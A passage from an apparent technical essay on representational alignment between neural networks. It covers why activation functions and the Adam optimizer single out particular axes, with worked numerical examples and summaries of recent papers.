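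Comparisons between language models may give different results. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong global alignment and weaker local alignment among open-weight models, roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language. None of these studies finds that separately trained models have exactly the same geometry, and none of their scores measures whether the models share axes.

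### Why two training runs can differ in geometry

The gap between vision and language models is unsurprising, since a caption leaves out much of what an image contains. Two runs of the same network on the same data should be closer. In the test-set experiment, the overlap between Pythia models trained from different seeds barely changed as the set grew. But even between such runs, the task doesn't require the distances to match.

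If an invertible linear map is applied to a hidden layer, the weights W that take the layer as input can be adjusted to cancel it. The task therefore fixes the layer at best up to such a map, and something else has to determine the distances between its activation vectors. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, can do this. Stretching the layer in one direction and compensating in W generally changes the penalty, but rotating the layer and compensating in W does not. Weight decay can therefore fix the layer's geometry while leaving its coordinates completely free.

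Shi and colleagues tested whether separate training runs agree in geometry, using linear autoencoders, networks without activation functions that compress and reconstruct their inputs. With plain gradient descent, no pair of runs met their criteria for agreement in neighbours, distances or CKA at any training set size. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upward. The results were less clear in networks trained on a large set of synthetic images. With weight decay and 250,000 images, distances in a nine-unit layer agreed in all 96 pairs of runs. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, however, neighbours in that layer also agreed in all 96 pairs without weight decay.

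The training objective also affects geometry. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a small idealised model, two contrastive objectives produce distances with the same order but different values, which is close to the pattern Gröger and colleagues describe. But this doesn't seem to explain the gap between pretrained vision and language models. If the order were the same, a curve that converts one model's distances into the other's would remove the discrepancy, but such a curve did hardly better than a straight line.

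### Finding the map from paired inputs

The most direct way to align two networks is to give both the same inputs and find the rotation that best maps one set of responses onto the other. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If X is network A's table of responses, Y is network B's, and the matrix M = YᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then the best orthogonal matrix is Q = UVᵀ.

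For networks A and B in the running example, M has rows (2.2, −3.4) and (4.6, 3.8). The first entry, for instance, multiplies B's first column by A's first column: 1.2 × 2 − 1.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2. In two dimensions we can find the answer without the decomposition. Minimising ‖X − YQ‖² amounts to maximising the sum of the entrywise products of Q and M. If Q is a rotation with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), this sum is

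(2.2 + 3.8) cos θ + (4.6 + 3.4) sin θ = 6 cos θ + 8 sin θ

The maximum is 10, at cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8. The squared entries of each table add up to 10, so the remaining squared difference is 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 = 0. The best reflection reaches a sum of 2 and leaves a squared difference of 16.

The first column of Q is (0.6, 0.8), the weights that recover A's first unit from B. With these weights, the snake detector fires only for B's snake. This alignment doesn't require labeling the snake picture for either network, but it does require showing both networks the same pictures and recording which picture produced each response.

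When the geometry matches exactly and the activations fill all D dimensions, D paired inputs with linearly independent responses determine Q. A single readout can require fewer paired inputs. With only the snake as a paired input, one rotation and one reflection fit equally well, but both have (0.6, 0.8) as their first column because A's response to the snake lies along the detector's axis. Real networks match only approximately, so averaging out the errors requires more inputs.

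Linear regression drops the requirement that the map preserve distances. Ridge regression chooses the matrix B that minimises ‖X − YB‖² + λ‖B‖², where the penalty λ keeps the weights small when there are few inputs. The solution is B = (YᵀY + λI)⁻¹YᵀX. In the example, λ = 0 gives the same map as Procrustes, and λ = 1 lowers the recovered response to the snake from 2 to 1.66, still above the detector's threshold of 1.5. Rotating Y doesn't change either term at the minimum, so a good regression fit, like a high CKA, doesn't show that the networks share axes.

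Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared 20 image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. They divided each layer's activations into principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) and used ridge regression to try to predict each component of one network from each of the other networks. Most of the 36,596 components had prediction scores near zero, but a relatively small subset could be predicted well from all the other networks. The same pattern appeared across 19 architectures and across nine training tasks.

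Such networks can still have similar geometry. The components that recur tend to be those with high variance, which contribute most to the distances, so two networks can have nearly the same distances and still differ in most of their smaller components. Some of the low scores may also reflect a lack of data, since the regressions used 872 images and each predictor network had about 1,800 units. If the low scores are real, they limit what any linear alignment step can do, because a readout that depends on a direction found in only one network can't be mapped to the others.

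Model stitching connects the first layers of one network to the remaining layers of another through a trainable affine map, then tests how well the combined network performs. According to Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that a network trained on objects and a network trained on places could be stitched together and still perform well, especially at early layers. Later work joined image encoders to language models through a single linear map, and the combined models could caption images and answer questions about them. The map can be trained on the error at the output, so stitching requires examples of the task but not the two networks' responses to the same inputs. As with regression, success shows that the networks' representations agree up to an affine map.

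### Similarities to shared anchors

The anchor method of Moschella and colleagues, described earlier, avoids fitting a map. If a₁, …, a_K are the activations for K anchors, an input with activations x becomes

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, a_K))

With the snake and the flower as anchors, the snake's coordinates are (1, −0.71), the rope's are (0, −0.71) and the flower's are (−0.71, 1) in networks A, B and C. A readout that fires when the first number exceeds 0.9 then detects the snake in all three.

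The method needs little data, since each network only has to respond to the K anchors. The anchors needn't be the same inputs, as long as they correspond. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes using parallel texts as anchors to connect models of different languages. But the method depends more than regression does on the networks having matching geometry, because a linear map that stretches some directions changes the cosines, and no fitting step corrects for it. This is one likely reason why the decoder that read cosines in the MNIST experiment described earlier had a larger error on a new encoder than on its own. The method also can't distinguish two inputs whose activations differ only in length, since their cosines are the same.

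### Translation without paired data

All of these methods need paired inputs, corresponding anchors or examples of a task. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs none of these. It applies to text encoders, models that turn a passage of text into a single vector, called an embedding. Vec2vec learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's using a collection of embeddings from each, computed from different texts.

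The translator has to satisfy several conditions. Translated embeddings should be statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the target space, which a second network checks during training. Translating an embedding to the target space and back should return the original. Translation should also preserve the inner products between embeddings. When Jha and colleagues removed this last condition for one pair of encoders, the share of translations whose nearest neighbour was the right text fell from 91% to zero.

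They trained each translator on a million embeddings from each encoder and tested whether a text's translated embedding was closer to its true embedding than to those of 8,191 other texts. Between encoders built on different pretrained models, it was closest in 82% to 100% of cases. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar material, ranging from 1% to 60% on medical records. Between text encoders and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so they ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. For one pair of encoders, reducing one side to 50,000 embeddings lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%.

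They also tried using no translator, which in effect tests whether the encoders agree in index. Between encoders built on different pretrained models, the two embeddings of the same text had an average cosine between −0.03 and 0.04, and the right match ranked about 4,100th out of 8,192, no better than chance. Between the three encoders built on BERT, an older language model, the average cosine was 0.38 to 0.68, and the nearest embedding was the right one at least 99% of the time. These three probably agree because they inherited their coordinates from the same or closely related pretrained weights, much as Brown and colleagues' networks inherited theirs from copied blocks.

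### Does geometry determine the map?

The success of vec2vec suggests an objection to the case against fixed readouts. If the shape of the data is enough to find the map between two networks, a network that shares A's geometry should need nothing else to use A's readout.

In the original example, the three points form an isosceles triangle, so we can't distinguish the snake from the rope by distances alone. Principal components don't help either. A's activations vary most along (1, 1) and less along (1, −1), and the snake and the rope lie on opposite sides along the second direction. Since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, swapping the snake and the rope gives an equally good match.

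Moving A's flower from (−1, −1) to (−1, −2) removes the ambiguity. The flower is now 3.61 from the snake and 4.12 from the rope, while the snake and the rope are still 2.83 apart, so all three sides of the triangle differ in length. If B is rotated as before, its flower moves to (1, −2), and its three responses are (1.2, 1.6), (−1.6, 1.2) and (1, −2). Only the first is 2.83 from one of the others and 3.61 from the other, so it is the snake. Identifying the other two in the same way gives three paired inputs, from which Procrustes gives Q. This procedure uses no labels and no record of which picture produced which response.

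So the objection is right that geometry can settle which point corresponds to which, but this is harder with real networks. If the flower were at (−1, −1.1), its distances to the snake and the rope would differ by only 2%, and a slightly larger mismatch between the two networks could make the wrong pairing fit better. Jha and colleagues also gave standard matching algorithms the embeddings of the same 8,192 texts from two encoders, in shuffled order. When the encoders were built on different pretrained models, even the best algorithm, which compares the distances within each set, matched almost none of the texts correctly. Vec2vec did much better, but it used up to a million embeddings from each encoder.

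Even a perfect match in geometry doesn't determine the readout weights. In the modified example, networks B and C have the same distances, but the snake detector needs the weights (0.6, 0.8) in B and (0, 1) in C. A rule that takes only the distances as input gives the same weights for both, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. A rule that gets both right has to use each network's activations in that network's own coordinates.

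## How activation functions single out some axes

The next layer can undo any rotation of a purely linear layer, but an activation function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. The simplest common example is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and replaces negative values with zero.

### One vector, rotated before and after

The values that enter an activation function are called pre-activations. Take a layer with two units and the pre-activations (2, −1), and use the 53-degree rotation that turned network A into network B in the running example. The result depends on the order of the two steps:

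| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Rotation, then ReLU | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Two more inputs show that the next layer can't compensate with some other matrix either. Suppose their pre-activations are (0.4, −2.2) and (−1.2, −3.4). ReLU turns these into (0.4, 0) and (0, 0), which the next layer can tell apart. If we rotate the pre-activations first, they become (2, −1) and (2, −3), and ReLU turns both into (2, 0), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

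The rotated and unrotated pre-activations have the same geometry. The geometries differ only after the ReLU.

### Which maps the next layer can undo

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which changes of coordinates survive an activation function σ. They looked for invertible matrices A for which some other invertible matrix B satisfies

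σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

When this holds, the next layer can cancel the effect of A by multiplying its weights by B⁻¹. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix A qualifies. For ReLU, three choices of x are enough to find every A that qualifies.

- Let x have −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Then ReLU(x) is zero, so ReLU(Ax) must be zero too. Since Ax is minus column j of A, that column has no negative entries.
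- Let x have 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Now Ax is column j itself, which ReLU leaves alone because it contains nothing negative. Column j of B must therefore equal column j of A, so B = A.
- Let x have 1 in position j and −t in position k, for some positive t. ReLU(x) contains only the 1, so ReLU(Ax) must equal column j. But if a row of A had positive entries in both columns, the entry of ReLU(Ax) in that row would be too small. Each row therefore has at most one positive entry.

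An invertible matrix has no all-zero rows or columns, so A has exactly one positive entry in each row and each column. A reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. These are the same maps that define agreement in axes.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that if every one of these maps sends a finite set of directions to itself, each direction in the set lies along some unit's axis, pointing either way. For example, (1, 1) can't belong to such a set because rescaling the second unit can turn it into (1, 2), (1, 3) and infinitely many other directions.

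Other activation functions differ mainly in the scale factors they allow. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a general theorem of Godfrey and colleagues that, under mild conditions on a nonlinear σ, every qualifying matrix reorders the units and multiplies each by a scale factor. The allowed scale factors are the numbers q for which σ(qx) = bσ(x) for some b and every x.

Suppose that multiplying a unit's input by a nonzero number q multiplies its output by a constant b, so f(qx) = b·f(x) for every x. For tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, the left side approaches 1 or −1 as x grows and the right side approaches b, so b is 1 or −1. The slopes at zero are q and b, so q = b. A tanh unit can therefore change sign but not scale. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Comparing slopes at zero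 gives q = b, and comparing curvatures gives q² = b, so q can only be 1.

| Activation function | What the next layer can undo exactly |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible map |
| ReLU | Reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| tanh | Reordering the units and flipping the signs of some of them |
| GELU | Reordering the units |

The table doesn't measure how strongly an activation function pushes features towards the axes. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a fixed slope instead of replacing them with zero, allows the same maps as ReLU for any positive slope other than 1. But with a slope of 0.99 it is almost linear, so a rotation would do very little damage.

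The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that these symmetries also relate different settings of the weights. If we reorder a layer's units and rearrange their incoming and outgoing weights to match, we get a network with different weights that computes the same function. *Relative Representations* (2024) offers this as a theoretical explanation for why networks with different initial weights develop similar representations. However, the symmetries only describe the copies we can make of one trained network, and don't show that a separately trained network will be one of those copies.

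### Rotating a trained network

Godfrey and colleagues tested the algebra on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 87% accuracy. They multiplied one layer's pre-activations by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled the units than when it was a random rotation. Both kinds of matrix disrupt the input to the later layers, but retraining can fully compensate only for the first.

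Brown and colleagues ran a harsher version of the experiment on a network of the same type with 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it, then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell substantially and did not recover, and the drop grew with depth. Error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error significantly.

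A trained layer depends on the axes along which its ReLU acts, but that doesn't mean each feature could have ended up on only one unit. Rotating the weights is harmful only after they have adapted to the ReLU. If the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, rotating them gives an equally likely starting point, and training from there should work just as well on average.

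The loss of accuracy also doesn't show that single units stand for anything recognisable. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with network dissection, which counts the units in a layer that match labelled visual concepts. They compared single units before and after a random rotation, which leaves the geometry unchanged. In a standard ResNet-50, an image classifier, the count fell as they rotated away from the native basis. It did not fall in a version they trained without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. In ConvNeXt, another image classifier, which has no activation function at that point, the count rose.

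This is fairly direct evidence that the ReLU is what aligns concepts with units. But the networks without it had far fewer matching units in any basis, so removing the ReLU also changed how much the method could detect.

### Moving the special axes

A cleaner test is to keep an activation function and change the directions along which it acts. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) did this with small autoencoders trained on images. In one of them, the layer studied had 24 neurons, but tanh acted along 48 directions that generally did not coincide with the neurons' axes. Bird used no normalisation or weight penalty, and chose an optimizer and initial weights intended to favour no axes. There was no activation function just before this layer, so any clustering had to come from the trained weights, not from tanh squashing the values.

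To look for clustering, Bird rotated a cone within the plane through two of the special directions. At each angle he recorded the fraction of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. After training, this fraction rose and fell in step with the special directions, whereas before training it stayed very low. In some planes it varied by around 90% of the images, but in many others it hardly varied, so the activations seem to have used only some of the 48 directions. Across Bird's experiments, activations did not cluster on the neurons' own axes when the activation function acted along other axes.

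Storing numbers along an axis doesn't by itself give that axis a special role, so the native basis and the privileged basis can differ. They coincide in most networks because the activation function is applied to each stored number separately. The evidence comes from small networks, and clustering doesn't show what a direction represents or whether another network would use it for the same thing.

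### When matching geometry forces matching units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a theorem about two networks, A and B. Suppose that an affine map carries A's pre-activations at some layer onto B's, that another does the same at the next layer, and that both maps are injective, meaning they never send two points to the same point. If both networks also use their units, in a sense explained below, then every used unit in A has its own matching unit in B, with the same pre-activation up to a scale factor. They describe this result as weak alignment implying strong alignment.

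The proof depends on the kink in the ReLU at zero. Suppose that B's pre-activations are A's rotated by 53 degrees, and that a series of inputs gives A the pre-activations (1, t), with t rising from 0.5 to 1. Both of A's units stay positive, so the pre-activations in A's next layer change at a constant rate as t rises. In B, the first unit's pre-activation is 0.6 − 0.8t, which reaches zero at t = 0.75. After that, the ReLU keeps the unit's output at zero. If B's next layer gives this unit any weight, the rate at which that layer's pre-activations change jumps at t = 0.75. An affine map would keep the rate constant, so no affine map can carry A's next layer onto B's.

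More generally, an injective affine map cannot add or remove kinks, so the kinks of the two networks must occur at the same inputs. Each unit produces its kink along the flat boundary where its pre-activation is zero. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so each unit in one network matches a unit in the other up to a scale factor.

A rotation is an affine map, so the theorem also covers two networks whose geometry matches at both layers. Unlike a score for one layer, perfect CKA scores on the pre-activations of two adjacent layers would therefore rule out a rotation that mixes used units, as in network B. They would still allow a reordering, as in network C.

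For ReLU, the scale factor may be negative, so this is looser than agreement in axes as defined earlier. Suppose that three units' pre-activations always sum to zero and the next layer weights the units equally. Flipping all three signs then leaves the next layer's input unchanged, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Each unit and its flipped partner have the same boundary but are active on opposite sides of it, so a readout of their activations would not transfer. Yamins and Nayebi also prove the theorem for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. There, curvature replaces the kink, and partners have exactly the same pre-activation. They expect similar results for GELU and tanh but don't prove them in full.

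### How many units must match

A ReLU unit counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its boundary and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The theorem also requires that no two used units in the same network have the same boundary. Yamins and Nayebi state the result as a lower bound:

fraction of A's units with a partner ≥ m(ε)/d

In this bound, d is the number of units in A's layer, ε is the loss that A achieves, and m(ε) is the smallest number of units in that layer that a network of the same design can use and still reach that loss. If the layer has 512 units and reaching that loss takes at least 384, then at least 75% of the units must match. If 50 units are enough, the guarantee falls to about 10%.

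Yamins and Nayebi take this to mean that hard tasks cause privileged axes. The exact theorem depends less on task difficulty than this suggests. It matches every unit that A uses, and a hard task only ensures that A uses many. If a network used all 512 units on an easy task, all 512 would be matched, provided the affine agreement held.

Nobody has measured m(ε) for a real network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m(ε)/d is probably not tiny, partly because language models keep improving as they grow. But that improvement only shows that extra capacity helps somewhere in the network, not that any given layer needs most of its units. They suggest estimating m(ε) by pruning units or retraining narrower networks.

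Real networks also agree only approximately up to an affine map, for which there is a softer bound:

fraction matched to within a chosen tolerance ≥ m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the affine fits at the two layers, and ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights between those layers in B. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the constant κ is positive for any suitably bounded family of networks, but they don't calculate it. If κ is small, the right side is negative, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore implies that units will match as the errors shrink towards zero, but it doesn't determine how many should match at the errors found in practice.

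### From the last layer back to the first

A second theorem assumes agreement at only one layer. If two networks agree up to an affine map at a late layer, and each earlier layer is minimal, then their units match in every earlier layer in the comparison. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. They prove it for almost all weight settings, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

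The argument works backwards through the layers. Once the late layers agree, we can write the same function of the input as two different weighted sums of ReLU units, one from each network. In a minimal layer, each unit produces at least one kink that no other unit in that layer shares. The other network must have a unit that produces the same kink, and under the theorem's conditions the two units must have the same pre-activation up to a positive factor. Minimality rules out a negative factor because it excludes sign flips that cancel out, like those in the three-unit example. The networks therefore agree one layer earlier, and the argument repeats.

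The approximate version weakens quickly with depth because each step back multiplies the possible error by a constant that depends on the networks. If that constant were 2, five steps would multiply the squared error in the bound by 1,024.

The proofs are also new, from an August 2026 preprint with an appendix of more than 100 pages. Yamins and Nayebi say that key steps of the zippering argument became clear while they were working with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro, and that they verified all the final proofs themselves.

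### How the assumptions can fail

The architecture singles out each ReLU unit's axis, but if a group of units is positive for every input in the data, ReLU acts as the identity on them. The network could then rotate the group, add a large enough bias to keep every value positive, and undo both changes in the next layer. Similarly, if two units have the same boundary, the network can divide their combined effect between them in many ways.

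Minimal networks have no such redundancy, but it is unknown whether trained networks are minimal or whether training avoids the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why training would favour these weights, but acknowledge that trained weights are far from evenly distributed over weight space. They give an example of two softplus networks that compute the same function with different intermediate units. The example works only if several weights take exact values, which is rare among random weights.

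Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, can break the affine agreement between networks. Suppose s, r and f measure how much snake, rope and flower an image contains, and vary independently. Networks A and B each have two units for these three features. Ignoring biases, A's pre-activations are (s, r + f) and B's are (s + r, f). If the features are equally common and important, neither arrangement is better. But no affine map takes A's pre-activations to B's, because A's contain r and f only as a sum. The theorem then doesn't apply, even if every unit is in use.

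Starting from the output doesn't avoid this. When a layer is too small for all the features, two networks can reach the same loss while making different errors, so their final layers need not agree either. If two networks pack their features the same way, the units matched by the theorem each mix several features.

The exact theorem also assumes a continuous range of inputs, so it doesn't apply to a finite set of photographs. It needs this assumption because a kink can be detected only if there are inputs arbitrarily close to it on both sides.

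Yamins and Nayebi took the name "zippering" from measurements that Thobani and colleagues published in 2025. In networks resembling AlexNet, an early image classifier, linear regression predicted one network's pre-activations from another's quite well. The prediction was much worse just after each activation function and recovered at the next layer's pre-activations. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the networks are using their nonlinear units, and argue that perfect linear agreement after the activation function would make those units irrelevant. This doesn't hold in general, since two identical networks agree perfectly at every point, however much they use their units. If two networks' units matched up to order and a positive scale, their activations would match as well after a ReLU as before it, because those are exactly the maps that give the same result whether applied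 before or after the ReLU. The drop suggests that many units in these networks do not match in this sense.

### The parts of a transformer

In a transformer's MLP layers, an activation function such as GELU acts on each hidden unit separately, so the hidden units' axes are privileged by construction. Yamins and Nayebi extend their theorem to MLPs with ReLU or softplus, showing that if two transformers agree up to an affine map in both the input and the output of an MLP, the hidden units they use in that MLP must match.

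Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, allow more changes of coordinates. Each attention head computes a table of queries Q and a table of keys K, and uses them only through the product QKᵀ. Replacing Q with QR and K with K(R⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix R, leaves this product unchanged. A similar change is possible in the part of the head that copies information. We therefore can't expect individual coordinates inside a head to match, although Yamins and Nayebi show that whole heads must match under further conditions.

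For the residual stream, agreement up to a linear map provably doesn't imply any match between coordinates. In an idealised transformer, we can apply the change of basis described earlier for word embeddings to the whole stream. For almost every choice of matrix, no coordinate of the new stream is a multiple of any coordinate of the old one.

Real transformers allow fewer such changes, because they usually normalise the stream before each layer uses it. LayerNorm, a common method, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Rotations that keep this direction fixed are still allowed, as with the correlation-based version of RSA. LayerNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, but the weights that follow can absorb those factors.

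A search for matching units in two transformers should therefore start with the hidden units of the MLPs. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that some coordinates of the residual stream also stand out.

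## How optimizers single out some axes

Rotating a transformer's residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match doesn't change the network's function. A feature should therefore point in an arbitrary direction and spread over all D coordinates, adding about 1/√D of its size to each, or about 3% when D is 1,280.

Trained models don't look like this. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those on any other coordinate. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues investigated why such large values lie on single coordinates. One possible cause was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

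### Gradient descent commutes with rotation

The weights of a network form one column vector w, and f(w) is the loss. The gradient ∇f(w) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent replaces w with w − η∇f(w), where η is the learning rate.

Now describe the same network in rotated coordinates, u = Rw, where R is an orthogonal matrix. The loss as a function of u is g(u) = f(Rᵀu), and by the chain rule its gradient is R∇f(Rᵀu). One step from u = Rw leads to

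Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w))

The right side is the ordinary step followed by the rotation. The next step starts from a rotated copy of the same weights, so the two runs remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. Gradient descent is therefore equivariant for any loss, not only for the logistic regression described earlier. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) prove the same for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. They note that it also holds with momentum, where each step uses accumulated past gradients.

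The proof covers rotations of the residual stream. If S rotates the stream, a matrix W that writes to it becomes SW, and a matrix W that reads from it becomes WSᵀ. Neither change affects the sum of the squared weights.

Initial weights usually come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction. If the architecture also treats all the stream's coordinates alike, gradient descent is as likely to produce a given trained network as any rotated copy of it. The streams of independently trained networks then differ by independent random rotations, even if their geometry matches perfectly. Training a fixed readout on other networks doesn't help then, as shown earlier.

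### Why Adam depends on the axes

Most transformers are trained with Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction, m equals the gradient and v equals its square. Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about η, whatever the gradient's size.

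Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, Adam's first step is (1, 1). The rotation from the running example, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), turns the gradient into (−1.4, 4.8), and Adam's first step in these coordinates is (−1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (0.2, 1.4), which is 37 degrees away from (1, 1).

| Rule | First step | Rotate, step, rotate back |
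|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Adam with one shared average of squares | (0.85, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |

The last row shows scalar-Adam, a variant that Singh (2026) uses in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* to isolate the cause. It divides both entries by the same number, the root of the mean squared gradient, which a rotation doesn't change. So the trouble comes from keeping a separate average of squares for each weight, not from adapting the step size as such. The order of squaring and rotating affects the result. Rotating the squares (9, 16) gives (−7.4, 16.8), while squaring the rotated gradient gives (1.96, 23.04).

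Singh also proves that a rule applying one fixed function to each entry of the current gradient commutes with every rotation only if that function is linear. The same restriction holds for activation functions, except that here the function acts on gradients. Adam does commute with reordering the weights and flipping their signs.

Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated queries and keys in their attention heads. Under gradient descent, the two copies remained equivalent apart from numerical noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%, so the choice of coordinates had changed what the heads learned.

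This shows only that Adam treats the stored axes differently from other directions, not that it produces outliers. In the example, the update (1, 1) is farther from the nearest axis than the gradient (3, 4), so a single step can spread an update across coordinates rather than concentrate it on one. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with Adam eventually makes a few coordinates large.

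### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

Elhage and colleagues first counted outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, which they ran on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Following Dettmers, they defined an outlier as a value in the residual stream above 6 or below -6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier.

To avoid depending on a threshold, they then used kurtosis, which measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For one token's activation vector x, with mean μ over its D coordinates,

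kurtosis = D · Σ(xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (Σ(xᵢ − μ)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers subtract 3 and report the excess.

If no basis is special, each feature points in a random direction. The coordinates of a random direction in many dimensions behave almost exactly like independent draws from a normal distribution, and so do the coordinates of a weighted sum of such directions. Their kurtosis, averaged over many tokens, should then be about 3.

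Suppose that 999 of 1,000 coordinates are draws from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the last coordinate is 20. The squares add up to about 1,400 and the fourth powers to about 163,000, so the kurtosis is about 83. Rotating the vector at random spreads the large value out to about 0.6 per coordinate and lowers the kurtosis to about 3. With an outlier of 100, the kurtosis before rotation would be about 830. The maximum kurtosis is roughly the number of coordinates, so wide models can reach higher values than narrow ones.

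In the 200-million-parameter model, the average kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

### Ruling out other causes

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because it subtracts the mean and has a separate scale factor for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and applies a single scale factor to the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

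Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested numerical precision as the cause instead. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large features on separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by much less than training from a different seed did.

Precision could still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a separate rotation for every read and write. Both trained essentially as well as the baseline.

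| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis where the layers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Far above 3 | Same coordinates as the stream |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as in the baseline |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

With the shared rotation, the outliers moved from the stream's own coordinates to those in which the layers' weights are stored and Adam averages the squared gradients. Independent rotations spread a large value on one axis of one layer over all the axes of the next, so the layers can't build up the same outlier together. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that Adam was responsible, but allowed that another mechanism might be involved.

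Their LayerNorm test shows that outliers can form without a scale factor for each coordinate, but it doesn't rule out that such factors can produce outliers by themselves. Later experiments showed that they probably can.

### Training without Adam

The direct test is to train the same model with another optimizer. In a 12-million-parameter transformer that learns to write simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam but stays close to 0 with SGD with momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so this comparison is practical only for a small model.

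In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They wanted Adam's speed without the outliers, so they built an optimizer called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This procedure turned (1, 1) into (0.2, 1.4) above. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

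| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times as long) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times as long) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp produces outliers even though it averages only the squared gradients, not the gradients themselves, so averaging the squares for each weight is apparently enough to cause them. OrthoAdam isn't rotation-equivariant, since it also has special axes, but these are random and unrelated from one weight matrix to the next, much as in the model with independent rotations.

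These models all used a single scale factor for all coordinates in their normalisation layers. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each coordinate its own factor, kurtosis rose from 3 to 381 with RMSNorm and to 188 with LayerNorm. So either ordinary Adam or separate scale factors can produce outliers without the other, and removing only one may not eliminate them.

The models in the table also used a modified softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into attention weights. Ordinary softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to attend to something, usually the first token. The modified version lets the weights add up to less. Kaul and colleagues regard the attention to the first token and the outlier coordinates as separate phenomena, but their longer runs with 130 million parameters only partly support this. The following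 values are the kurtosis on all tokens after the first:

| Model | Neither change | Modified softmax only | OrthoAdam only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 141.5 | 144.2 | 20.2 | 7.3 |
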